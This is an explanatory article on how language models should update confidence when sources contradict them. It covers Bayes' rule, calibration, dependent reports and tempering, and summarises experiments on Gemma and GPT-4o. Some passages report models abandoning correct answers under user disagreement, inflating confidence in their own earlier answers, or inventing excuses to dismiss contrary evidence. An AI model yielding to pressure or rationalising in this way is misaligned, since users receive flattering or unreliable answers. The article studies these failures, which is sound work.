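# How AI systems should revise graded beliefs when credible evidence contradicts them

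## What it means for an AI system to hold and change a degree of belief

A degree of belief is how confident someone is that a claim is true. For example, a person can think rain is likely without being sure of it. Philosophers and probability theorists have long studied how degrees of belief should change when new evidence arrives. The question has become practical because many people now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer factual questions. After a model answers, it can then receive contradictory information from a user, a search result or another program.

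Suppose a user asks when a railway bridge opened. The model answers 1932 and puts its confidence at 90%. The user pastes in an entry from a good encyclopedia, which gives 1933. The model could keep 1932 as the likelier year but lower its confidence to 60%. It could apologise, switch to 1933 and treat that date as certain. Or it could say that the encyclopedia's date must be that of the official ceremony, not the first train, and stay at 90%.

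### Putting numbers on a belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior is the credence before a given piece of evidence (here 0.9), and the posterior is the credence after it (0.6 in the first of those replies). Whether 0.6 is correct depends on how much more probable such an entry would be if 1932 were wrong than if it were right. If it would be six times as probable, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.6.

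A single answer cannot show whether 0.9 was a sensible probability. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the statements prove true across many answers. Of a hundred answers at 0.9, about ninety should be right; if only seventy are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration alone does not make the probabilities informative. A forecaster who knows that half the statements in a set are true can say 0.5 every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the true statements from the false ones.

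The Brier score penalizes uninformative credences. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if not), averaged over cases, and lower is better. For the statement that a bridge opened in 1932, a credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true, and a credence of 0.6 scores 0.16. If the bridge opened in 1933 instead, the scores are 0.81 and 0.36. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

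People also minimize their expected penalty under this score by reporting their real credence. Someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.33 from saying 0.9. Economists therefore encourage truthful forecasts by paying people according to the score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method does not carry over to language models, because a model can be promised money but cannot receive it, and it is unclear whether it would care.

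### Weights and context

A language model can hold information about the bridge in two places: its weights, which are numerical parameters set during training, and its context, which is the text before it when it answers, including its own earlier replies. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so the encyclopedia entry changes only the context. In a new conversation, the model will start from 1932 again unless someone puts the entry, or a note of it, into the new context.

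The context also contains any reasoning the model has just written (its chain of thought), which can substantially affect the probability it gives. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning came before, even though the evidence was the same. A "prior" from one run and a "posterior" from another can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence in between, so a study of updating has to follow a single run or average over many.

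### Four ways to read a credence

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three common ways of estimating what a model believes: the probabilities of its answer tokens, the consistency of its answers over repeated sampling, and the confidence it states when asked. A fourth way is to have a second model rate its text. These methods can give different estimates for the same model on the same question.

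Token probabilities are the measure taken most directly from a model's computation. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When answer options are numbered, the probability of "2" is therefore a natural measure of the model's credence in option 2, but the raw figure can be badly off. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used four-option factual questions and found GPT-4o's token probabilities so extreme that the best correction divided their logarithms by 4.1. Between two options, that turns a raw 0.99 into about 0.75. After the correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 5 percentage points. They also note that confidence shifts with the position of each option, which is not evidence about the answer. In free text, a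 model with no doubt about the year may still split its probability between "1932" and "In 1932". Many commercial systems do not expose token probabilities.

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask for it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gives the model a question and some evidence, then asks for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This often fails outright with small models because their stated confidence stays too close to the maximum to show an update. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

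Larger models seem to have a more substantial basis for their stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found that six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variance in its stated confidence, while the network's internal activity at the position just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted that activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. So the stated confidence reflects some evaluation of the answer that the model made before it reached the request for a rating. However, token probabilities were slightly better at telling this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

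The probabilities a model reports can also depend on the format in which it is asked for them. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compared two requests at the same points in a game. One asked for probabilities for the top few candidates plus a remainder, and the other asked for probabilities for every candidate. When asked for every candidate, the model failed to list which ones were still in play. This was one model in one game, but it shows how a change of format can be mistaken for a change of belief.

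Repeated sampling estimates a model's credence from how often it gives each answer, without asking it for a number. If the model is asked the bridge question ten times with some randomness switched on and answers 1932 eight times, its credence in that date is taken to be 0.8. This method assumes that the variation in the answers reflects the model's uncertainty, an assumption that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls sampling faithfulness. The assumption may fail, because training could have left a model with one stock answer to a question it has little information about, and ten identical replies would then look like certainty. If credences estimated by sampling break the laws of probability, the model's credences may be incoherent or the sampling may have misrepresented them.

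A second model's rating is useful for long replies that contain no number, but tone may affect it. A phrase such as "You raise a good point" may lower the rating even though the conclusion has not changed. The rater's own belief about when the bridge opened may also bias the rating.

### Is a changed answer a changed belief?

If the model now says 1933, it may have changed its belief about the bridge or only its output. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that correct updating cannot settle which. The argument concerns causal judgments and draws on David Hume. Wu says that a rule for changing probabilities doesn't explain where the thinker got the content of the judgment (experiential grounding), how that content becomes available across many cases (general organization), or what makes the thinker believe it instead of merely supposing it. The last of these matters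 for the bridge example, because correct calculation doesn't require belief. A scientist can correctly compute predictions from a theory she thinks is false.

Wu supports this with a small construction in which two systems face a hidden switch that is on or off with equal probability. The correct response to an input bit is to repeat it if the switch is off and flip it if the switch is on. A single example reveals the switch's position. Both systems then correctly update from 0.5 to certainty, and both report the same probability when asked. But only one uses that probability in responding. The other always repeats its input, so it answers wrongly whenever the switch is on. Wu grants that this would be an odd design for a competent reasoner, but the reports alone cannot rule it out.

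The same worry applies to experiments in which assistants gave up correct answers after a user disagreed. The model may have recomputed its response, adopted a more agreeable conversational role, or changed an internal commitment. Wu makes the question more precise using the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief, on which believing a statement means having a credence in it that stays above one half under every supposition compatible with one's beliefs. A model could not switch its answer from 1932 to 1933 if it believed 1932 in this sense, the objection was compatible with everything it believed, it revised by Bayes' rule, and both answers faithfully expressed its beliefs. If it does switch, at least one of those conditions failed, but the experiments do not show which.

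Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network instead, and ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four standards, all of them matters of degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of probability and survives rewording, so that 0.9 for "the bridge opened in 1932" goes with 0.1 for the denial.
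- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works for bridges, arithmetic and job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on it in working out what to write.

High accuracy alone is poor evidence that a decoder tracks truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers retested a decoder that had scored above 80% on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences, so it had been tracking something other than truth.

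There is some evidence that models use internal confidence to decide whether to answer. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues extracted a direction in Gemma's internal activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions, then pushed the activity along it. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence end and 7.0% at the high-confidence end, which is a large causal effect. However, the researchers defined "high confidence" by the margin between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the direction may partly encode willingness to answer.

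Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for a belief at one moment and deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs before and after new evidence should be related. A representation could therefore meet all four standards, and we still wouldn't know whether the switch to 1933 was a change of belief.

Another approach is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour, without examining its internals. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some requests were for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best of these models,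 a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at higher confidence when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test using simulated diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's stated probability captures all the information it has about whether a patient is ill, then knowing its decision as well should not help predict the illness. The decisions did help, but only a little in the strongest models. So stated probabilities in strong models summarize that information fairly well, at least for one-off decisions. Neither study measured how the stated probability changes after the model receives contradicting evidence.

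Plain assertions also call for caution, because "you're right, it was 1933" may not commit a model to anything in the way it would commit a person. A person who says "it opened in 1933" implies that they believe it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences of this kind. The models mostly identified the sentences as odd, and accepted the same words far more readily from a speaker who was only reading them aloud. But their judgments about what a speaker must have in mind did not match their judgments about what the speaker could say, and in their written reasoning they tended to recall the paradox as a known rule. The test used an imaginary speaker, so it bears only indirectly on a model's own assertions.

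Unless a study has measured internal states, a model's "credence" is best taken to mean its expressed credence, the number that one of the four methods yields. "The model lowered its credence to 0.6" then describes a measurement and leaves open whether anything in the network counts as a belief.

### Oscillation and rationalisation

Suppose the bridge conversation continues after the apology. The user writes "actually, I think you had it right", and the model returns to 1932 with a credence of 0.9. When the user expresses doubt again, the model switches back to 1933. This is oscillation, meaning repeated reversals of a credence beyond what the evidence justifies. Some reversals are justified. If the encyclopedia supports 1933 and the railway's own records then turn up supporting 1932, the credence in 1932 should fall and then rise again.

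Rationalisation is producing reasons to dismiss contrary evidence because of the conclusion already held, so that the credence does not fall as it should. The story about the official ceremony might be true, but it is suspect if the model would have found a similar story to dismiss any source with a different year and would not have questioned a source that agreed. This is rarely visible in a single reply, but one can check many replies for belief entrenchment, a statistical pattern in which updates tend to favour the prior belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) found that more entrenchment was correlated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, after controlling for the choice of model and prompt. This does not establish that entrenchment caused the worse scores.

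If one general readiness to yield governs how a model responds to all objections, lowering it to prevent oscillation leads to rationalisation, and raising it to prevent rationalisation leads to oscillation. Suppose the model at 0.9 receives either a bare "are you sure?", which carries almost no information about the bridge and warrants no change, or the encyclopedia entry, which warrants a drop to 0.6. A model that yields equally to every objection might drop to 0.6 in both cases, which is wrong for the bare question, while a model that never yields stays at 0.9 in both, which is wrong for the entry. The model that never yields must also respond to the entry while keeping its position, and the easiest response to write is an excuse for dismissing it.

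No intermediate setting lets the model respond correctly to both messages, so it has to tell them apart. This case is simplified, and real systems may well have more than one such setting, but it matters for how people test them. If every objection in a benchmark is mistaken, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer. It can also get one by always giving in, if every objection is correct.

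## How far one contradiction should move a belief

The encyclopedia entry and the bare "are you sure?" differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the statement is true as if it is false. Evidence against a statement has a ratio below 1, which is easier to interpret when inverted. The encyclopedia entry was six times as probable if 1932 was wrong, so it counts six to one against 1932.

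### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.90 is therefore odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. In this form Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a credence, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 that a bridge opened in 1932, and a source says it did not. The source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. It would therefore deny the 1932 date 80% of the time if the date were wrong and 20% of the time if it were right, so its denial divides the odds by 4. They fall from 9 to 2.25, which is a credence of 0.69. The model should be much less confident, but should still think 1932 is more likely right than wrong. If a second source, equally accurate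 and independent of the first, also denies the date, the odds fall to 0.56, a credence of 0.36, and the model should now think 1932 is probably wrong.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, dividing the odds by 4 means subtracting 2 from the log-odds, whatever the credence was before. Here are the same steps from a prior of 0.90 and from a prior of 0.99:

| Disagreeing sources | Log-odds from 0.90 | Credence | Log-odds from 0.99 | Credence |
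|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 6.63 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −0.83 | 0.36 | 2.63 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −2.83 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −4.83 | 0.03 | −1.37 | 0.28 |

The model that starts at 0.99 drops only 3 percentage points after the first source, but this isn't stubbornness, because its log-odds fall by exactly as much as those of the model that starts at 0.90. A strong prior makes credence fall slowly at first because the log-odds start higher, but the fourth source lowers this model's credence by 33 points.

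The exception is a credence of exactly 1. Its odds are infinite, and infinite odds divided by 4 are still infinite, so no number of fallible sources can lower it. Differences between credences just short of 1 also matter. Someone at 0.99 and someone at 0.9999 would act alike in most situations, but it takes four of these sources to bring 0.99 below one half and seven to bring 0.9999 below it. Small models' near-maximum stated confidence is therefore a problem for updating as well as for calibration, because a model that starts too high will end too high even if it makes every update correctly.

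### What sets the likelihood ratio

Calling a witness "80% reliable" is ambiguous. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) ask whether the figure is the chance that a statement is true given that the witness asserts it, or the chance that the witness asserts it given that it is true. They add that the figure may differ between true and false statements. Bayes' rule requires both the chance that the witness would assert the statement if it were true and the chance that the witness would assert it if it were false.

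Suppose three automated fact-checkers each object to 80% of the wrong dates they see, but the first also objects to 2% of the right dates, the second to 20% and the third to 60%. An objection is then 40 times as likely for a wrong date as for a right one with the first checker, 4 times with the second and 1.33 times with the third. One objection should therefore lower a credence of 0.90 in a date to 0.18, 0.69 or 0.87, respectively. The results differ only because the checkers object to right dates at different rates.

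"80% reliable" can also mean that 80% of a checker's objections are justified, but this reading can badly mislead. If half the dates it checks are wrong, an objection multiplies the odds that a date is wrong by four. But if 80% of the dates are wrong, a checker that objected at random would have the same record, so its objections give no evidence that a date is wrong.

The number of possible wrong answers also matters. Suppose the source names a year from eleven candidates. The model assigns 0.90 to 1932 and 0.01 to each of the others, and the source is right 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. If it names 1933, the credence in 1932 falls to 0.65, a little lower than in the yes-or-no case. If a second independent source also names 1933, the credence falls to 0.05, compared with 0.36 after two yes-or-no contradictions, because two independent sources would rarely make the same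 mistake when ten are possible. The effect is weaker if errors cluster. Errors about dates may do so because people can confuse, for example, the year a bridge was finished with the year it opened.

A bare "are you sure?" is very weak evidence of an error because people ask it about right answers too. If a user asks it after 33% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 to 1 in favor of an error, and a credence of 0.90 in the answer should fall to 0.89. If the user asks it after every answer, the credence should not move. The ratio depends on who is asking. A teacher who asks it after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones gives the pupil three-to-one evidence of an error. A model usually has little idea what kind of questioner it has, so a ratio close to 1 is the sensible default unless something in the conversation suggests that the user has checked the answer.

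The question can still be a good reason to check, but the model should revise its credence based on what the check finds. If it redoes a calculation and finds a mistake, its credence should drop. If it gets the same result, its credence should stay about the same or rise a little.

These examples all treat the source's accuracy as fixed, but a very implausible report can also be a reason to trust its source less.

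### Reports that share an origin

Multiplying the ratios for two reports is correct only if the reports are independent once we fix whether the statement is true, meaning that one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Otherwise, we have to calculate the second report's ratio taking the first report as given. If a website copied its date from the encyclopedia, it would give 1933 whether or not 1933 was right, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

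An AI system often doesn't know whether one site copied another. Suppose the second source is equally likely to have copied the first or to have checked for itself with 80% accuracy. If 1932 is wrong, the second source will repeat the contradiction 90% of the time (50% by copying and 40% by checking). If 1932 is right, it will do so 60% of the time (50% by copying and 10% by checking wrongly). The second report is therefore 1.5 times as likely if 1932 is wrong as if it is right, and it lowers the credence from 0.69 to 0.60. If the second source had certainly checked for itself, the credence would fall to 0.36.

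When a search returns many pages, an AI system can make a large error by counting copies of one report as independent evidence. Suppose its credence in a claim is 0.90, and it finds a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The report should lower the credence to 0.69, and finding ten copies of it should not lower the credence further. Treating the copies as independent would lower it to less than one in 100,000.

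Sources can also share evidence without copying each other's conclusions. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three people in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. Each has a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny, only because it is sunny there 80% of the time. Multiplying their odds gives 64:1, a credence of 0.98, though nobody has looked at a forecast. Dividing by the shared starting odds of 4:1 once for each person after the first corrects this, giving 4:1, or 0.8. If one of them then reads a forecast and reports 0.9, only the rise from 4:1 to 9:1 counts as new evidence.

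Language models face a version of this problem because their priors come from training text. If that text included the encyclopedia entry, the model's 0.90 for 1932 may already partly reflect it, and a user who pastes it in would be partly repeating old evidence. But a model can be trained on an entry and retain little of it, so it would also be wrong to treat the entry as no new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Bayes' rule can account for the overlap once someone has estimated it, but it doesn't provide the estimate.

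### Uncertain evidence and the order of reports

So far the model has known what each source said and doubted only whether it was right. Sometimes the evidence itself is unclear. Suppose the user uploads a scan of an old railway notice with a smudged last digit. The model's credence in 1932 would be 0.60 if the notice gave 1933 and 0.95 if it did not. After examining the scan, the model is 70% sure that the notice gives 1933. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965, which weights the two conditional credences by the new probability of the evidence:

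new credence = 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.705

The rule assumes that the scan's appearance bears on the opening date only through what the notice says. If that holds, and the model used Bayes' rule to get the 70%, the rule gives the same answer as applying Bayes' rule directly to the scan's appearance (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025, *Jeffrey Pooling*).

Jeffrey's rule takes the 70% as an input and leaves open how the model should reach it, so the result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on some statement, then receives a report giving it a probability of 0.8, followed by another giving it 0.3. If each report resets the credence, the model ends at 0.3, or at 0.8 if the reports arrive in reverse order. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the later evidence overwrites the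 earlier.

In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field revised Jeffrey's rule so that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. In his version, each piece of evidence has a factor that multiplies the odds, and Jeffrey's rule then adjusts the other credences. A report of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so its factor is 4, and a report of 0.3 has a factor of 3/7. Starting from even odds, the model ends at odds of 12 to 7, a credence of about 0.63, whichever report comes first.

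The resetting version goes wrong because a new credence reflects everything the model has learned, both old and new. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s, as Wagner recounts in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. Two people who start with different credences and learn the same thing should therefore end with different credences, but the ratio of new odds to old odds, known as the Bayes factor, should be the same for both. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that the order of updates is no longer a problem if identical learning means identical Bayes factors. When the evidence is certain, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio.

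Resetting can also make the result depend on the order of the reports when they concern different statements. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a voter who is 40% confident that one candidate will win and 50% confident that another will, and who thinks the two results are linked. One columnist gives the first candidate 80%, and another gives the second candidate 60%. If the voter resets to each columnist's figure in turn, the second candidate ends at 60% or 74%, depending on which column the voter reads first. If the voter uses factors instead, the second candidate ends at 72% and the first at 76% in either order.

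The factor has to apply to odds because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a credence of 0.7, for example, cannot double. Jeffrey once tried to simplify Field's method by using ratios of new to old probability, but Wagner shows that in Jeffrey's own example the intermediate "probabilities" add up to 441/437, slightly more than 1.

A rule can give the same answer in either order and still be a bad rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that a "stubborn" rule, which never changes the credence, passes this test trivially. A model that explained away every contradiction would pass it too. They prove that multiplying odds is the only rule that always gives the same answer in either order and meets four other conditions. The stubborn rule fails one of these, symmetry, which requires that swapping the two opinions make no difference. Symmetry suits people who are equally well informed, so the proof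 doesn't cover a novice and an expert.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's version, which tied the factor to a sensory stimulus, would push a credence towards 1 if someone looked at the same smudged notice again and again. Wagner replies that the method doesn't need this physical interpretation. If the factor measures what someone learns, a second look has a factor of 1 when they learn nothing new from it, just as a copied report does.

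Treating a stated probability as a factor also assumes that 0.5 is the neutral report, which is often false. Easwaran and colleagues describe a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team. If he would say 0.6 with no particular information, then 0.6 is neutral, and his report of 0.8 has a factor of 2.67 instead of 4.

Resetting is sometimes right. Suppose two people share all their information and agree on 0.7, and one then gathers more evidence and returns with 0.8. The other should adopt 0.8, because it already reflects all the evidence they both had. If both instead gather evidence independently and each returns with 0.8, they should settle on about 0.87, since each has found something the other lacks. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) draws a similar distinction, in which Jeffrey's rule suits correcting a belief and multiplication suits adding to it. How a model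 should treat a 0.8 from another program therefore depends on whether the number already includes the model's own evidence or is a separate opinion to combine with it.

### When the likelihoods are guesses

The main objection to this method is that a model doesn't have the true likelihood ratios. Bayes' rule requires estimating how likely each source's report would be if the statement were true and if it were false, which Easwaran and colleagues call unrealistic even for people. The result depends heavily on these estimates. If a source's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, one contradiction should lower a belief of 0.90 to somewhere between 0.79 and 0.50. Errors also compound across sources, so five independent sources with estimated likelihood ratios of 4 to 1 have a combined ratio of 1,024 to 1, but if each ratio is really 2 to 1, the combined ratio is 32 to 1.

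A common reply is to temper the update, which means raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the credence unchanged. With a power of one half, a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes 2. The first disagreeing source then lowers the credence from 0.90 to 0.82, and the second lowers it to 0.69. The final credence is right if the second source copied the first, because a single untempered update also ends at 0.69. It is also right if the sources are independent but correct only two thirds of the time, because their likelihood ratio is then 2.

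The expected Brier score shows what tempering gains and costs. Suppose the prior of 0.90 is well calibrated and the model takes a source to be 80% accurate. The table gives the expected score after one report, which may agree or disagree with the model (lower is better):

| True accuracy of the source | Ignore the report | Full update | Tempered update (power ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
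| 67% | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

If the source is as reliable as the model estimates, tempering loses about 30% of the improvement the report could have brought. If the source is less reliable than that, a full update is slightly worse than ignoring the report, while a tempered update still helps. The loss from tempering grows as good evidence accumulates. Two accurate, independent sources should be enough to turn the model against 1932, but with a power of one half it takes four.

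Tempering is also open to an objection in principle. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) note in *Understanding Bayesianism* that Bayes' rule is only a rearrangement of the product rule, which gives the probability that two things are both true, so someone who believes their own likelihoods and tempers anyway is contradicting themselves. The best defence is that they don't fully believe those likelihoods. For a single yes-or-no report from a source assumed to be 80% accurate, raising the likelihoods to the power of one half has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule with 67% accuracy, so tempering can be an ordinary update with a more cautious estimate of the source.

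Using one power for all evidence is still crude. Suppose a model at 0.90 mistakes "are you sure?" for four-to-one evidence against its belief. Tempering with a power of one half limits its drop to 0.82, but it should have stayed at 0.90. The same power also weakens the encyclopedia entry, which now takes the model to 0.79 instead of 0.60. Using a separate power for each source would avoid this, and Easwaran and colleagues mention a 1982 rule by Robert Bordley that gives each expert their own power. But choosing those powers well requires knowing how far to trust each source, which is most of what the model needed to work out the likelihood ratio.

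## How language models weigh a source that contradicts them

The hardest part of deciding how much to update is judging how far to trust the source. An experimenter can remove that difficulty by telling the model how often the source is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with an invented adviser and compared each change in a model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The figures that follow come from the preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026 as *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*.

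### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Each question asked for the latitude of a city and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma 3 12B, the Google model that the researchers studied most closely, answered about 76% of these questions correctly. They calibrated the model's token probabilities and used them to measure its confidence in the option it chose.

The model then received the question again, with a message about a second language model, the adviser. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of 10 points. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The model's first answer was either visible in the context or also replaced by "xx". The researchers ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations. The adviser was fictional, so they chose its answer to fit each combination.

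"xx" measures a model's initial confidence, then removes its first answer from the context to test the model as if it had never answered, which is impossible with people.

They compared the model with an ideal observer that starts from the model's initial confidence and takes the adviser's stated accuracy literally. If the model's initial confidence is 0.90 and an 80% accurate adviser disagrees, the ideal observer's confidence falls to 0.69.

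### Two opposite errors

Asking Gemma the question twice did not in itself distort its confidence. When it saw neither its first answer nor any advice, its confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right on average (an error of 0.001).

Opposing advice moved the model's confidence much too far. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's, and supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model from 0.90 to 0.36, the right credence after opposing advice from two independent advisers of that accuracy. The actual excess varied with the adviser and must have been largest for weak advisers, because an adviser who is always right should bring the credence to 0, and it cannot go lower.

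Part of the gap between 2.58 and 1.095 comes from the probability scale. A confidence of 0.90 can rise by only 0.10, and the ideal observer already rises by 0.07 when an 80% accurate adviser agrees, so the ratio for supporting advice could not exceed about 1.4 in that case. The overreaction to opposing advice is clear without the comparison, though, from the confidence at which the model stopped switching. With two options, an ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy:

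| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | An ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma nearly always switched answers when its confidence was below a threshold and rarely when it was above. The ideal observer also has a sharp threshold, but Gemma's was in the wrong place. Gemma usually abandoned an answer it held with 0.75 confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, though advice that is no better than a coin toss should have changed nothing.

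Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect, making it less likely to change that answer. Across all types of advice, it changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the answer was visible and the adviser didn't disagree, Gemma never changed it. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favor an option because one has already chosen it. Gemma's confidence was also 0.21 higher on average when the answer was visible, although the answer added no information about the city.

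In an ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, so both errors occur together. The next table shows how far final confidence was above (+) or below (−) the ideal observer's in three models:

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, first answer hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| No advice, first answer visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Adviser disagrees, first answer hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
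| Adviser disagrees, first answer visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks nearly perfect in the last row only because its two errors cancel on average. If a long conversation pushed its first answer out of the context, the same advice would leave it underconfident by 0.34. GPT-4o's errors did not cancel. When an adviser disagreed with its first answer, it switched in 83.8% of cases if that answer was visible, only slightly below the 87.9% if it was hidden. GPT-4o was also underconfident before any advice, so the advice explains only part of its underconfidence.

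All three of these models overreacted to opposing advice, with ratios of 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. The choice-supportive bias also appeared in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which changed its mind in 42.6% of cases when its answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. The researchers could not compare o1-preview's confidence with the ideal observer's because OpenAI does not provide the model's token probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to use the advice at all, and switched more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%).

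### Is a model's own answer evidence?

The ideal observer gives no weight to a visible first answer, which is slightly too strict. The averages imply that Gemma changed roughly one answer in eight when it saw neither its first answer nor any advice, so its second reading of a question was not identical to its first. The first answer could therefore contain some information that the second reading missed.

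That information is too weak to justify a rise of 0.21. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.76, about the same as its accuracy. Raising it to 0.97 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten to one. Even if the earlier answer came from an independent source that was right 76% of the time, the ratio would be only about three to one, and confidence should rise to 0.91.

Kumaran and colleagues tested two other explanations for the bias. The first was that the model simply copied the visible answer. To test this, they gave it an easy question (which of two numbers is even) and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. The second explanation was that the model relied more on text in the context than on facts stored in its weights. But the bias remained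 when the researchers used invented cities and put all their latitudes in the context.

The bias disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma were weighing evidence, the pattern should be the reverse, because another model's answer is more independent than its own and should count for more. However, this prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so the change in attribution may not fully explain the result.

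*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect without that complication. Six open-weight models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating made the ratings better calibrated.

The visible answer may have raised the model's commitment to an option more than its belief in it. Confidence was measured as the probability that the model would write "a" or "b" next, and a context that already contains "My answer is b" could make another "b" more likely for reasons unrelated to latitude. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, draws the same distinction for the confidence that models report. In either case, the measured confidence overstated the probability of being right,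 since the unchanged answers were no more accurate than before.

### Taking the stated accuracy at face value

Gemma revised its beliefs more than the ideal observer when the adviser disagreed, and doubt about the adviser would not explain this. The ideal observer accepts the user's claim that the adviser, another program, is 90% accurate. An assistant could reasonably doubt that claim, so the ideal observer is not obviously the right standard. But a model with such doubts should treat the disagreement as weaker evidence and revise its beliefs less than the ideal observer does.

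A better defense of Gemma is that users may be more likely to pass on a contrary opinion when they already suspect a mistake. The message would then be evidence of a mistake even if the adviser is only 50% accurate. But to justify giving up an answer held with just under 0.77 confidence, such a message would have to be more than three times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. A prompt that explains that 50% is random chance gives little reason to infer so large a difference.

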